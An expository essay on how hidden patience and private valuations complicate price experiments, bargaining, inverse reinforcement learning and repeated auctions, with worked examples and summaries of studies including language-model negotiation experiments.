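Shops that test prices face the same ambiguity across all their shoppers. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) examines a common method in online retail. A shop switches at random between its usual price and a small discount, then compares sales at the two prices to estimate how many sales it would lose at a higher price. Price-tracking websites reveal the pattern to shoppers, so some who arrive on a full-price day wait for the discount.

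Let p be the full price, d the discount and r the probability of a discount on any given day. In a long experiment, a buyer pays the full price if

v ≥ p + r × d × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

If an item is priced at 100 and discounted by 10 one day in five, a buyer with a δ of 0.5 pays full price if they value it at 102 or more, while a more patient buyer, with a δ of 0.9, does so only at 118 or more. The patient buyer with a valuation of 110 therefore behaves just like any buyer with a valuation of 95, passing up the item at 100 and buying it at 90.

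Waiting makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is. When discounts are small, the shop's estimate of price sensitivity is too large by a factor of 1 + rδ ÷ (1 − δ), even if it counts only sales to customers who arrived that day. In this example the factor is 1.2 when δ is 0.5 and 2.8 when δ is 0.9. The shop could divide by the factor if it knew δ, but impatient buyers who are very sensitive to price can produce the same sales as patient buyers who are less sensitive. Wu and colleagues prove that no analysis of a two-price experiment can reliably recover the true effect of price, however long the experiment runs and even if all buyers are equally patient.

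Adding a third price solves the problem. Suppose the shop also offers a double discount, and each discount has probability r. Comparing sales at the two discounted prices gives an estimate that is too large by the same factor as before. Comparing the full price with the single discount gives an estimate that is too large by a bigger factor, 1 + 2rδ ÷ (1 − δ), because a buyer who sees the full price has more to gain by waiting. Twice the smaller estimate minus the larger one equals the true effect for any δ. For example, if raising the price by 1 truly reduces sales by 10, r is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the two estimates are 28 and 46, and 2 × 28 − 46 = 10.

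The correction works even when buyers differ in patience and when patience is correlated with valuation. Much as in the seller's example, the shop must set prices at random and buyers must know the probabilities. The correction measures demand across a population, so the shop still does not learn whether a particular customer who left was patient or unwilling to pay.

### Discount factors in economic models

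A more general version of this result applies to *dynamic discrete choice models*, which explain a series of choices by current payoffs and discounted future ones. Without further assumptions, any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1 fits the observed choices perfectly with suitable payoffs. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

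Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a short proof that works backward in time. Economists can measure an option's payoff only relative to some reference option, whose payoff they set to zero. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices reveal the payoffs directly. One period earlier,

log-odds of choosing the option = current payoff + δ × advantage in expected future payoffs

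The log-odds on the left side come from the data, and the last period determines the future advantage. For any discount factor δ, some current payoff makes the two sides equal. If the log-odds are 1 and the future advantage is 2, the current payoff is 0 when δ is 0.5 and −0.8 when δ is 0.9. The same step then works for every earlier period. A change in the payoffs can offset any change in the discount factor, just as a change in the valuation does in the seller's example.

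Researchers have usually dealt with this by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95 or by assuming a particular formula for payoffs. A better-founded approach is to find something that changes a person's future payoffs but not their current ones, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. The expected price q does this in the seller's example, since it affects the value of waiting but not of buying now.

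Abbring and Daljord describe an American drug insurance plan whose members paid 25% of their drug costs while their yearly total was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A given drug costs a member the same at a yearly total of $1,500 as at $2,400, but at $2,400 the member is much closer to the higher rate. Members who cut back shortly before the $2,510 limit are taking the future into account, and how much they cut back is evidence about their discount factors.

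An exclusion restriction narrows the possible discount factors but may leave more than one. In a numerical example by Abbring and Daljord, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. Someone who cares little about the future may respond to a large change in it the same way someone who cares a lot responds to a small change.

The answer is unique in many problems where one choice ends or resets the problem, such as whether to replace a bus engine, if future prospects vary enough. Choosing between buying and waiting is one of these problems, because buying ends it. The answer can also be unique when there is a known last period and payoffs do not change over time. Choices in the last period then reveal the payoffs, and choices just before it reveal the discount factor. A seller's final offer creates such a last period.

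These results assume that the distribution of random errors is known. Abbring and Daljord note that if it is left almost unrestricted, every discount factor may fit the data again. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, notes that most applications also assume a formula for payoffs, so it is hard to know how much of the answer comes from the exclusion restriction.

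People also tend to discount the step from now to later more steeply than an equal step between two later dates. A common model of this *present bias* multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor, β. In the seller's example, the slope would then give β × δ instead of δ. A slope of 0.54 fits both a buyer with a δ of 0.54 and no present bias and a buyer with a δ of 0.9 and a β of 0.6. Abbring and colleagues found that the usual data can give a precise estimate of the product but poor estimates of the two factors. They suggest looking for preference reversals, such as when a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow but would choose two apples in a year and a day over one in a year.

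### Rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the corresponding problem in artificial intelligence. A learner watches an agent act and tries to work out its reward function, the score the agent is trying to maximise. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a general criterion. A response model assigns a pattern of behaviour to every possible reward function, and the learner cannot tell two reward functions apart if the model assigns them the same pattern.

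Assumptions about rationality matter here as much as assumptions about patience. Under the logistic formula, only the ratio of reward to noise affects behaviour, so doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. The seller avoids this ambiguity because prices are in money. By varying the price in a single final offer to many identical buyers, it could estimate both the valuation and the noise. In a more extreme case, an agent that always picks the worst option under some reward function acts exactly like one that always picks the best option under the negative of that function. Only an assumption about rationality can rule out the first explanation.

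Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour is not enough to determine an agent's reward. They show that if the agent's choices contain randomness of a known form, a learner can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. The unknown constant is mostly harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change which action is best in a task that never ends.

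The learner must know the discount factors for this to work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies a learner that does not know them. In a toy problem with demonstrations from two experts, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid from 0 to 1 had a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions produced large errors on new tasks. Only the true discount factors fitted when the learner had the full sets of demonstrations.

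As the errors on new tasks show, a wrong explanation starts to matter when circumstances change. An agent that mistakes the patient buyer for the impatient one will predict this buyer's responses correctly as long as the buyer expects the next price to be 50. But the agent loses money if, for instance, it makes a final offer of 60 to someone who would have paid 100.

### Traces of patience on eBay

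Real buyers and sellers leave some evidence of their patience, though often outside the offers themselves. eBay's Best Offer feature lets a buyer propose less than the asking price, and the two sides can then exchange counteroffers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) used data from this feature and linked buyers' patience to lower prices.

*Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) uses the buyer's choice of shipping as a measure of patience, commenting that buyers who chose slower delivery "may indeed be more patient". For used goods, buyers who chose the slowest option paid about 7 percentage points less, relative to the item's usual selling price. For new goods, there was no statistically significant difference.

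The caution in that comment seems right. Slow shipping is cheaper, so it may attract thrifty buyers, who would probably bargain harder however patient they are. The choice of shipping also accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in the prices of used goods, so it is a very weak guide to any one buyer. And buyers choose shipping after the price is settled, so the choice can help a seller only in later dealings with the same person.

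A seller's asking price can reveal how willing they are to accept an offer. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) compared items listed at multiples of $100 with items at nearby prices. The round-priced items received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell, and their sellers were more likely to accept a given offer.

Goods at round prices might be worse in some way that buyers can see and researchers cannot. Backus and colleagues tested for this with British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site. A price that is round in pounds is usually not round in dollars, so British and American shoppers saw different-looking prices for the same item. The comparison supported the view that the round number itself affects buyers' behaviour.

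It is less clear what a round price reveals about the seller. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), an earlier version of the study, interpreted it as a sign of impatience, partly because offers on these items arrived 6–11 days sooner. In a later draft, Backus and colleagues took no position on whether a seller's weakness comes from impatience, the effort of bargaining or poor alternatives. A buyer who sees an asking price of $300 can infer that the seller will probably settle for less, but not why. That is enough to decide what to offer today, but probably not to predict how the seller will react if a rival buyer appears.

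Slow replies are similarly ambiguous. A buyer who takes two days to answer may be patient, not very interested in the item, or just busy. Fong's *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, which uses data from millions of eBay negotiations, found that sellers are more likely to accept a buyer's offer the longer the buyer delays, and that talks are more likely to fail when the seller delays.

### Implicit discount factors of language models

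Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, tried to estimate a language model's patience from the prices it agreed to. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took turns making offers, starting with the seller. The seller's cost was $1,000, the buyer's valuation ranged from $1,000 to $2,900, and both agents knew both figures. The instructions described the agents either as patient or as busy and keen to close a deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price, but did not give them discount factors.

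Where the valuation was at least $2,000, the seller's average share of the surplus was about 78% when both agents were in a hurry and 63% when both were patient. In Rubinstein's model, if both players have the same discount factor, the share of the player who proposes first is

1 ÷ (1 + δ)

Solving for δ gives about 0.28 for the hurried agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. The difference is in the expected direction.

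The estimates assume that the agents play as Rubinstein's model predicts, that each knows what the item is worth to the other, and that they are equally patient. If their patience differs, a single price cannot determine both discount factors. A share of 78% fits two players who each have a δ of 0.28, but it also fits a seller with a δ of 0.9 facing a buyer with a δ of 0.74.

The assumption about what each agent knows matters, as another condition in the same experiment shows. Both agents were again in a hurry and the buyer still knew the seller's cost, but the seller did not know the buyer's valuation. The average price fell to roughly the midpoint between cost and valuation. Applied to that price, the formula would give a discount factor of 1, or perfect patience, even though the agents had the same instruction to hurry. The figure of 0.28 is therefore better read as a summary of how one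 instruction affected prices in one setting than as a stable trait of the model. Deng and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra is now several generations old.

Bergemann and colleagues use "patience" differently, to describe how a model bargains. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five more recent models and found that this patience, together with ambitious opening offers and measured concessions, was associated with the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. A deal in their game is worth the same whenever the agents reach it, so a model that holds out may be following a good tactic. Its persistence is not evidence of how it would bargain if delay reduced the deal's value.

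## Counterparties with a reason to conceal

A buyer may refuse a price worth paying so that the seller will believe the buyer's valuation is low and ask for less. For example, a buyer with a valuation of 100 may deliberately copy one with a valuation of 60, and will stop if copying becomes too expensive. The patient and impatient buyers who both stopped at 55, by contrast, were not trying to look alike.

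Types *pool* when they act alike, so the seller can't tell from their behaviour which type it faces, and *separate* when they act differently. In *signalling*, the party with private information reveals it through its actions, such as holding out for weeks to show that a price really is too high. In *screening*, the party without the information offers a choice that different types will make differently, such as between a high price today and a lower one next month. *Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that binds nobody.

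### What makes words or delay credible

A buyer's claim that "I can't pay more than 60" is cheap talk, and on its own it should not change the seller's belief. A buyer who values the item at 100 wants the seller to believe it just as much as a buyer who values it at 60, so both would say it. Cheap talk can be informative when different types of speaker want the listener to believe different things. For example, round asking prices on eBay bring lower offers but a better chance of a sale. That trade-off appeals to sellers who care more about selling than about the price, and other sellers don't want to imitate them.

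Delay can be credible even when every type wants to make the same impression, because some types lose more by waiting than others. Suppose the seller offers a price of 55 now or 30 in the next round, and the buyer's discount factor δ is 0.5. A buyer with a valuation of 100 gains 45 by buying now or 70 by waiting, which is worth only 35 today. A buyer with a valuation of 60 gains 5 by buying now or 30 by waiting, which is worth 15 today, so only this buyer waits.

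With a δ of 0.9, the buyer with the higher valuation gets 63 from waiting, so this buyer now waits too. The seller would have to delay the lower price by five rounds for this buyer to prefer paying 55. The wait needed to prove a low valuation therefore depends on the buyer's patience, and a seller who does not know it cannot tell how much a given delay proves.

### Two offers to one buyer

Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be 100 or 60, and the seller has zero cost and does not discount later payments. If the seller can make only one offer, a price of 60 always sells and earns 60, while a price of 100 sells half the time and earns 50 on average. With two offers, the seller can ask for 100 and then, if the buyer refuses, for 60. If the buyer does not anticipate the second offer, each type pays its full valuation and the seller earns 80 on average, which is the whole surplus.

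A buyer who looks ahead knows that a price of 60 is coming. Under the same acceptance rule as before, the highest first price that a buyer with a valuation of 100 accepts is

100 − 40δ

If the seller asks for 100 anyway, both types of buyer refuse and then buy at 60. The seller has to lower its first price to separate them.

| Buyers | Best first price | Second price | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
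| Ignore the future | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Look ahead, δ = 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Look ahead, δ = 0.9 | 64 | 60 | 62 |

The buyer with the higher valuation keeps 20 in the second row and 36 in the third. Economists call this gain an *information rent*, because the buyer earns it only by knowing something the seller does not.

Threatening to hold the price at 100 would not help. After a refusal, the seller thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the buyer's valuation is 100, so a final price of 100 earns at most 50 on average, while a price of 60 earns 60. The buyer can work this out too, so the buyer would not believe the threat.

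If the seller could make a binding promise to wait ten rounds before cutting the price, a buyer with a δ of 0.9 would pay about 86 at the start, and average revenue would rise to 73. But if nothing enforces the promise, a seller that loses anything by waiting would rather break it and sell immediately once the buyer has refused.

### The Coase conjecture

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good faces an extreme form of this problem, because it competes with its own later offers. If it can change its price very often, a buyer loses almost nothing by waiting one round, so δ is close to 1. Average revenue in the example, 80 − 20δ, then falls toward 60, the same as with a single offer. More generally, the *Coase conjecture* holds that a seller who can revise its price quickly and cannot commit to future prices will sell almost immediately at close to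 the lowest valuation, or at close to cost if some valuations are that low.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates how much revenue a seller loses by being unable to commit to a price, for valuations between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 rounds. A seller who can commit earns 0.25 on average by asking for 0.5 and never lowering the price. A seller who cannot commit has more chances to learn from refusals and revise the price, but earns 0.058, less than a quarter as much.

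The conjecture does not hold in every equilibrium. As *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) notes, Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that equilibria can support any profit from zero up to the full monopoly level as the time between offers shrinks to zero. The high-profit equilibria depend on the seller's reputation. Buyers expect prices to stay high as long as the seller has never cut them too fast, and the seller keeps prices high to preserve that expectation. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) says this result applies when the lowest buyer valuation is zero, so the result would not help the seller in the example, who can always sell at 60.

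### Hidden patience

Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, extended his game of alternating offers to a case where player 2 has one of two levels of patience and player 1 does not know which. He found that there is typically only one equilibrium within a class that restricts what player 1 may infer from unexpected moves, and that it depends on player 1's initial belief about player 2's patience.

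If player 1 thinks a patient opponent is likely, player 1 opens with an offer generous enough for both types to accept. If player 1 thinks an impatient opponent is likely, player 1 opens with an offer that only the impatient type accepts. The patient type refuses and makes a counteroffer, which player 1 accepts.

A simplified calculation shows why the line between the two cases falls where it does. Suppose player 1 has a δ of 0.9 and player 2 has a δ of either 0.9 or 0.5. With full information, player 1 would keep 53% of the pie against the patient type and 91% against the impatient one. Now suppose a refusal convinces player 1 that the opponent is patient. An impatient opponent could then refuse, copy the patient type's counteroffer and keep 53% one round later, which is worth 26% today. Player 1 must therefore offer at least 26% and can keep at most 74%.

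This demanding offer yields 74% if player 2 is impatient. If player 2 is patient, it yields 47% a round later, worth 43% today. The generous offer yields 53% in either case. The demanding offer is better only if player 1 puts the chance of an impatient opponent above 32%.

Player 1's initial belief thus affects both what it earns and what it can learn. Both types accept a generous offer, so player 1 never finds out which type it faced. An agent that starts out fairly sure its counterparties are patient may keep making generous offers and never collect the evidence that would correct that belief.

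### Private information on both sides

So far only one side has had something to hide. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have something to hide, no negotiation procedure can make every worthwhile deal happen, given the premises below. A deal is worthwhile when v, the item's value to the buyer, is greater than c, its cost to the seller. The proof needs all of the premises, and dropping any one can make fully efficient trade possible.

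- *Both v and c are private.* If c were public, a rule that lets the buyer purchase at cost would produce trade exactly when v exceeds c. All the surplus would go to the buyer.
- *The possible values and costs overlap.* If every buyer valued the item above 60 and every seller's cost were below 40, a fixed price of 50 would always work.
- *Every value within each range is possible.* Suppose instead that v is 100 or 40 and c is 0 or 60, all equally likely. Let the price be 50 when the reports are 100 and 0, 60 when they are 100 and 60, and 40 when they are 40 and 0. A buyer with a value of 100 who claims 40 saves 10 if the seller's cost is 0, but loses a gain of 40 if it is 60. Honesty pays, and the same holds for the seller.
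- *Value and cost are independent.* If they tend to rise together, each side's report is evidence about the other's. The procedure can then add side bets that a liar expects to lose.
- *Each side says whatever serves it best.* If an auditor could check both sets of books, the parties could trade whenever v exceeds c and split the gain.
- *Either side can walk away after learning its own value or cost.* If both sign a binding contract beforehand, an efficient procedure exists, but some types will later regret having signed.
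- *No outsider pays.* Suppose the buyer pays c, the seller receives v and a third party covers the difference. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. The subsidy equals the entire gain from trade.

A known example shows how much the parties lose. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, analysed a procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Let v and c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium,

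buyer's price = ⅔v + 1/12

seller's price = ⅔c + ¼

The buyer's offer meets the seller's asking price only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. Trade is worthwhile half of the time but happens only 28% of the time. Because the missed deals are the small ones, the parties still realise 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case.

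Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest language models left some gains unrealised. When both price limits are private, even perfect bargainers would miss some deals, so counting every missed deal as a mistake holds negotiation agents to an impossible standard.

### Learning from a buyer who plans ahead

A buyer who meets the same seller many times has a reason to conceal its valuation, because the seller can use its past bids to set later prices. In online advertising, an exchange auctions the space on a web page each time someone opens the page. When only one advertiser bids, the seller's revenue depends on its minimum price. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, point out that the firms bidding for advertisers may face the same seller billions of times a day. These firms can afford to bid below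 their true values now so that the seller's algorithm sets lower prices later.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, asked what a seller can achieve against such a buyer. The seller announces a pricing algorithm and offers one item in each of T rounds. The buyer studies the algorithm and plays whatever strategy is best over all T rounds. The buyer discounts the future and the seller does not.

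The usual measure of success, regret, compares a seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual responses. Amin and colleagues show that this measure fails when the buyer conceals their valuation. Suppose a buyer with a valuation of 1 refuses everything above 0.05. A good learning algorithm will soon offer 0.05. No fixed price would have earned more from those responses, so regret is small even though the seller has lost 95% of the value. Their alternative, *strategic regret*, compares revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepts every price up to their valuation.

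The main result depends on the buyer's *horizon*,

H = 1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹

Over a long sequence, H is about 2 for a δ of 0.5, 10 for a δ of 0.9 and 100 for a δ of 0.99. If the buyer does not discount, H equals T. With valuations between 0 and 1, every pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least H/12 for some buyer. A seller facing an equally patient buyer therefore loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Regret can be *sublinear*, meaning that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, only if the buyer discounts the future more than the seller does.

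The proof reduces the long game to a single sale.

1. In a single sale, no seller can come within 0.1 of the full valuation for every type. Suppose one could. A buyer with a valuation of 0.5 would pay more than 0.4 on average, and would agree to this only if they received the item more than 80% of the time. A buyer with a valuation of 1 could imitate them and gain more than 0.4. This buyer would therefore pay less than 0.6, and the seller would fall short by more than 0.4.
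2. Any repeated game can be turned into a single sale by picking one round at random, with probabilities proportional to the discount factors 1, δ, δ² and so on. The buyer's expected gain in this sale is the total discounted gain divided by H. A buyer who already plays the best strategy in the long game cannot gain by posing as another type, so step 1 applies.
3. The seller's loss in the long game is at least H times its loss in this single sale, because the seller counts late rounds in full while the single sale gives them little weight.

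The result limits the seller's earnings but does not limit what it can learn about the buyer's valuation. A seller that picked its prices at random would soon learn the valuation, because the buyer could not influence later prices by refusing a good one and so would have no reason to pretend. The buyer gains a reason to pretend when the seller uses what it has learned to set prices.

Amin and colleagues also give an algorithm that works when the buyer is impatient enough. It starts at the highest possible price and lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, about 1% when there are 10,000 rounds. Holding out gains the buyer only a slightly lower price, so the buyer soon prefers to buy. Regret grows no faster than H√T, and the seller can choose the size of the cuts without knowing δ.

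Later algorithms brought the loss much closer to the minimum, but with a single price per round it still grew with T, though very slowly, as it does even for buyers who do not strategise. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removed this growth by offering the buyer two options in each round. For example, if the seller knows that the valuation is between 37.5 and 100, the buyer may take the whole item for about 57 or a 37.5% share of it for about 14. Buyers with valuations above 68.75 prefer the whole item. The share can also be a probability of receiving the item, or a lower level of service.

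The seller repeats the same menu for many rounds and stops selling for good if the buyer ever switches options. A buyer who wants to appear to have a low valuation must therefore accept the worse option throughout, which costs more than the later discount is worth. After each phase, the range of possible valuations shrinks by at least three-eighths. Total regret is proportional to H, regardless of the number of rounds, and Zuo proves that no menu can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

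Unlike the gradual price cuts, the menu method takes δ as an input, because deterring patient buyers from lying requires longer phases. A seller that underestimates the buyer's patience would make the phases too short, so hidden patience remains a problem even for an algorithm built to uncover a hidden valuation.

A seller may also need to learn how strongly its buyers strategise. *SALE* (2026) estimates this from the records of returning buyers. Its regret bound includes a term inversely proportional to the rate of usable repeat purchases.

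All of these methods rely on the seller keeping to an announced algorithm. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who cannot make that commitment. In the paper's model, naive buyers accept any price up to their valuation, while sophisticated buyers plan ahead. If all buyers are sophisticated, some valuations are close to zero, and δ is at least 0.5, then there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away in every round and learns nothing.

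Over two rounds, the presence of naive buyers, who always answer honestly, can reduce the seller's revenue further. It makes a refusal better evidence of a low valuation, so a bluff is more convincing. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the presence of naive buyers eliminates the equilibrium with free items. Patel and colleagues found other equilibria in which the seller learns and earns a substantial share of what it could earn with commitment. Similar equilibria exist even without naive buyers, so the theory does not determine which outcome to expect.

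A buyer agent that learns how to bid can be exploited by an auctioneer who knows its algorithm. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, recounts earlier work in which such an auctioneer could extract the whole value of the items from a bidder using a common learning algorithm. Zhao shows how to protect the bidder. The algorithm has to adjust how often it uses each bid across the bidder's whole range of values, instead of learning a separate bid for each value. If every bidder uses such an algorithm, the auctioneer's average revenue cannot exceed that of the best one-off auction by more than an amount that shrinks to zero over time.

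### Language models with something to hide

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested language models in a bargaining game where the buyer has a reason to conceal demand from the seller. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with a message attached, for up to ten rounds. At these prices, the most profitable order equals average demand. A buyer with high demand has more profit to share, and so has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

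The study covered 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a buyer who moves first reveals its type and the seller accepts at once. When the seller moves first, a buyer with high demand accepts, while one with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer in round 2.

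| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

The seller's cost is public here, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out full efficiency. The models came close to full efficiency but took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium. After discounting for delay, they realised 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in equilibrium. Nearly all the loss-making deals involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that do not reason before answering.

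The opening offers help explain the delay. When buyers opened, those with high demand asked for 78 units on average and those with low demand for 42, so the quantity revealed the buyer's type. When sellers opened, they proposed about 60 units, the average of the best orders for the two types. That quantity suits neither type, whereas the equilibrium offer screens them. Negotiations took about as long when buyers opened, even though their offers revealed their type, because the two sides kept haggling over the price.

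Liang and Xu also had a separate language model classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning. Buyers with high demand posed as the other type in about 14% of their turns, and buyers with low demand in about 1%. Buyers with low demand tried to signal their true type in 65% of turns, compared with 22% for buyers with high demand. Both differences fit the theory. In theory, buyers with high demand should also bluff more when they are impatient, because revealing their type then hurts them more, but they bluffed less. Against an equally patient seller, their bluffing rate was 9% with a δ of 0.4 and 18% with a δ of 0.9. They also disclosed their true type in nearly half of their turns. The models seem to respond to the motive to bluff, but not to when it is strongest.

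Neither side had to infer the other's patience. Each prompt stated both discount factors, along with the costs, the resale price and the odds of each demand level. The results therefore show how models use a known discount factor:

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Buyer's share, models | Buyer's share, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 13% |
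| 0.9 | 0.4 | 71% | 91% |

The more patient side generally did better, but by much less than in equilibrium. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But all the factors in that analysis explain only about 15% of the total variation, so even a stated discount factor predicts any single outcome poorly.

The seller had to infer only the buyer's demand, which had two possible values with known odds. Even here, good outcomes are limited evidence that the seller inferred it. A buyer who asked for the quantity it could best use would reveal its demand, and the seller could reach an efficient deal by agreeing to that quantity and bargaining over the price. Liang and Xu leave uncertainty about the other side's patience to future work.

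The maker of a model also affected how it bargained. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. When top models from different makers met, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as the seller. An agent that could tell which model it faced would probably predict its responses better than one that assumed all counterparties bargain alike, although these figures will change with each new release.

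In another experiment, Liang and Xu varied the discount factor in an agent's prompt while holding its owner's true discount factor fixed. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if the prompt gave a lower figure, such as 0.7. The seller's prompt stated the same lower figure as fact, so the seller had no reason to doubt it. Outside the experiment, a buyer's claim about its own patience would be cheap talk.

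## Acting well without knowing the counterparty's type

An agent can sometimes take the best available action without learning anything about the counterparty. If a seller can make only one offer and the buyer is equally likely to value the item at 100 or 60, the seller does best by asking for 60, which both types of buyer accept.

The *value of information* is how much more an agent can expect to earn if it learns something before it acts. A seller who knew every buyer's valuation would charge 100 or 60 accordingly and earn 80 on average instead of 60, so full knowledge is worth 20. A market report that identifies the right valuation 80% of the time is worth 10. One that is right 60% of the time improves the seller's belief but is worth nothing, because it gives the seller no reason to change its price. Even after a report of 100, charging 100 would earn 60 on average, the same as charging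 60.

Training cannot make up for information an agent does not have. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent that scores 1 for matching a coin flip and 0 otherwise. The agent averages 1 if it can see the coin, but 0.5 if it cannot, however long it trains.

### Learning and earning

The most informative price may not be the most profitable, so an agent selling to many buyers has to decide how much to spend on learning. Suppose an unknown share of buyers value the item at 100 and the rest at 60. Every buyer accepts a price of 60, so the seller learns nothing about the share by charging it. If the share is 90%, a seller who stays at 60 gives up 30 per buyer on average. If the share is 50%, each trial of the higher price costs 10 on average, so 100 trials cost about 1,000 and measure the share to within about ten percentage points. Whether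 to run them depends largely on how many buyers are still to come. Besbes and Zeevi (2008) studied this problem for a seller with limited stock and a fixed selling season in *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function*.

Regret measures how much an agent loses while learning, compared with using the best fixed price throughout. The table compares different growth rates of regret over T rounds, ignoring constant factors and setting the largest possible gain per round to 1.

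| Regret grows with | Total after 10,000 rounds | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 31,623 | 0.03 |
| T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton worked out these rates for a seller who posts a price to each new buyer. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper, *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, with founding the study of learning from posted prices. They considered three kinds of buyers:

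- If all buyers share one unknown valuation, regret grows only with log log T, which is below 5 even for a billion buyers. *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) builds on this limit.
- If each valuation is a random draw from one unknown distribution, no algorithm can beat √T. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) notes that Kleinberg and Leighton's own algorithm comes close to this rate under some assumptions about demand.
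- If the valuations can follow any sequence at all, regret grows with T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

In the last two cases, the seller learns to price well without learning what any particular buyer would have paid. The results rely on each buyer coming only once. This matters because, as Amin and colleagues showed, returning buyers may refuse a price they would otherwise accept, in order to bring later prices down.

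### A broker between two strangers

Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral Trade*, studied an agent that acts as a broker. In each round, a new seller and a new buyer arrive, and the broker names one price. They trade if the price is at least the seller's cost and at most the buyer's valuation. A ride-hailing platform is in roughly this position. The broker keeps none of the money and tries to maximise the total surplus from trade.

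| What the broker sees after each round | Assumptions about costs and valuations | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both private figures | Random, from one unknown distribution | √T |
| Who accepted and who refused | Random, independent of each other, with bounded densities | T^(2/3) |
| Who accepted and who refused | Random, but only one of those two conditions holds | T |
| Either of the above | Any sequence | T |

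"Bounded densities" means that the probability is spread out, so that no exact figure is especially likely.

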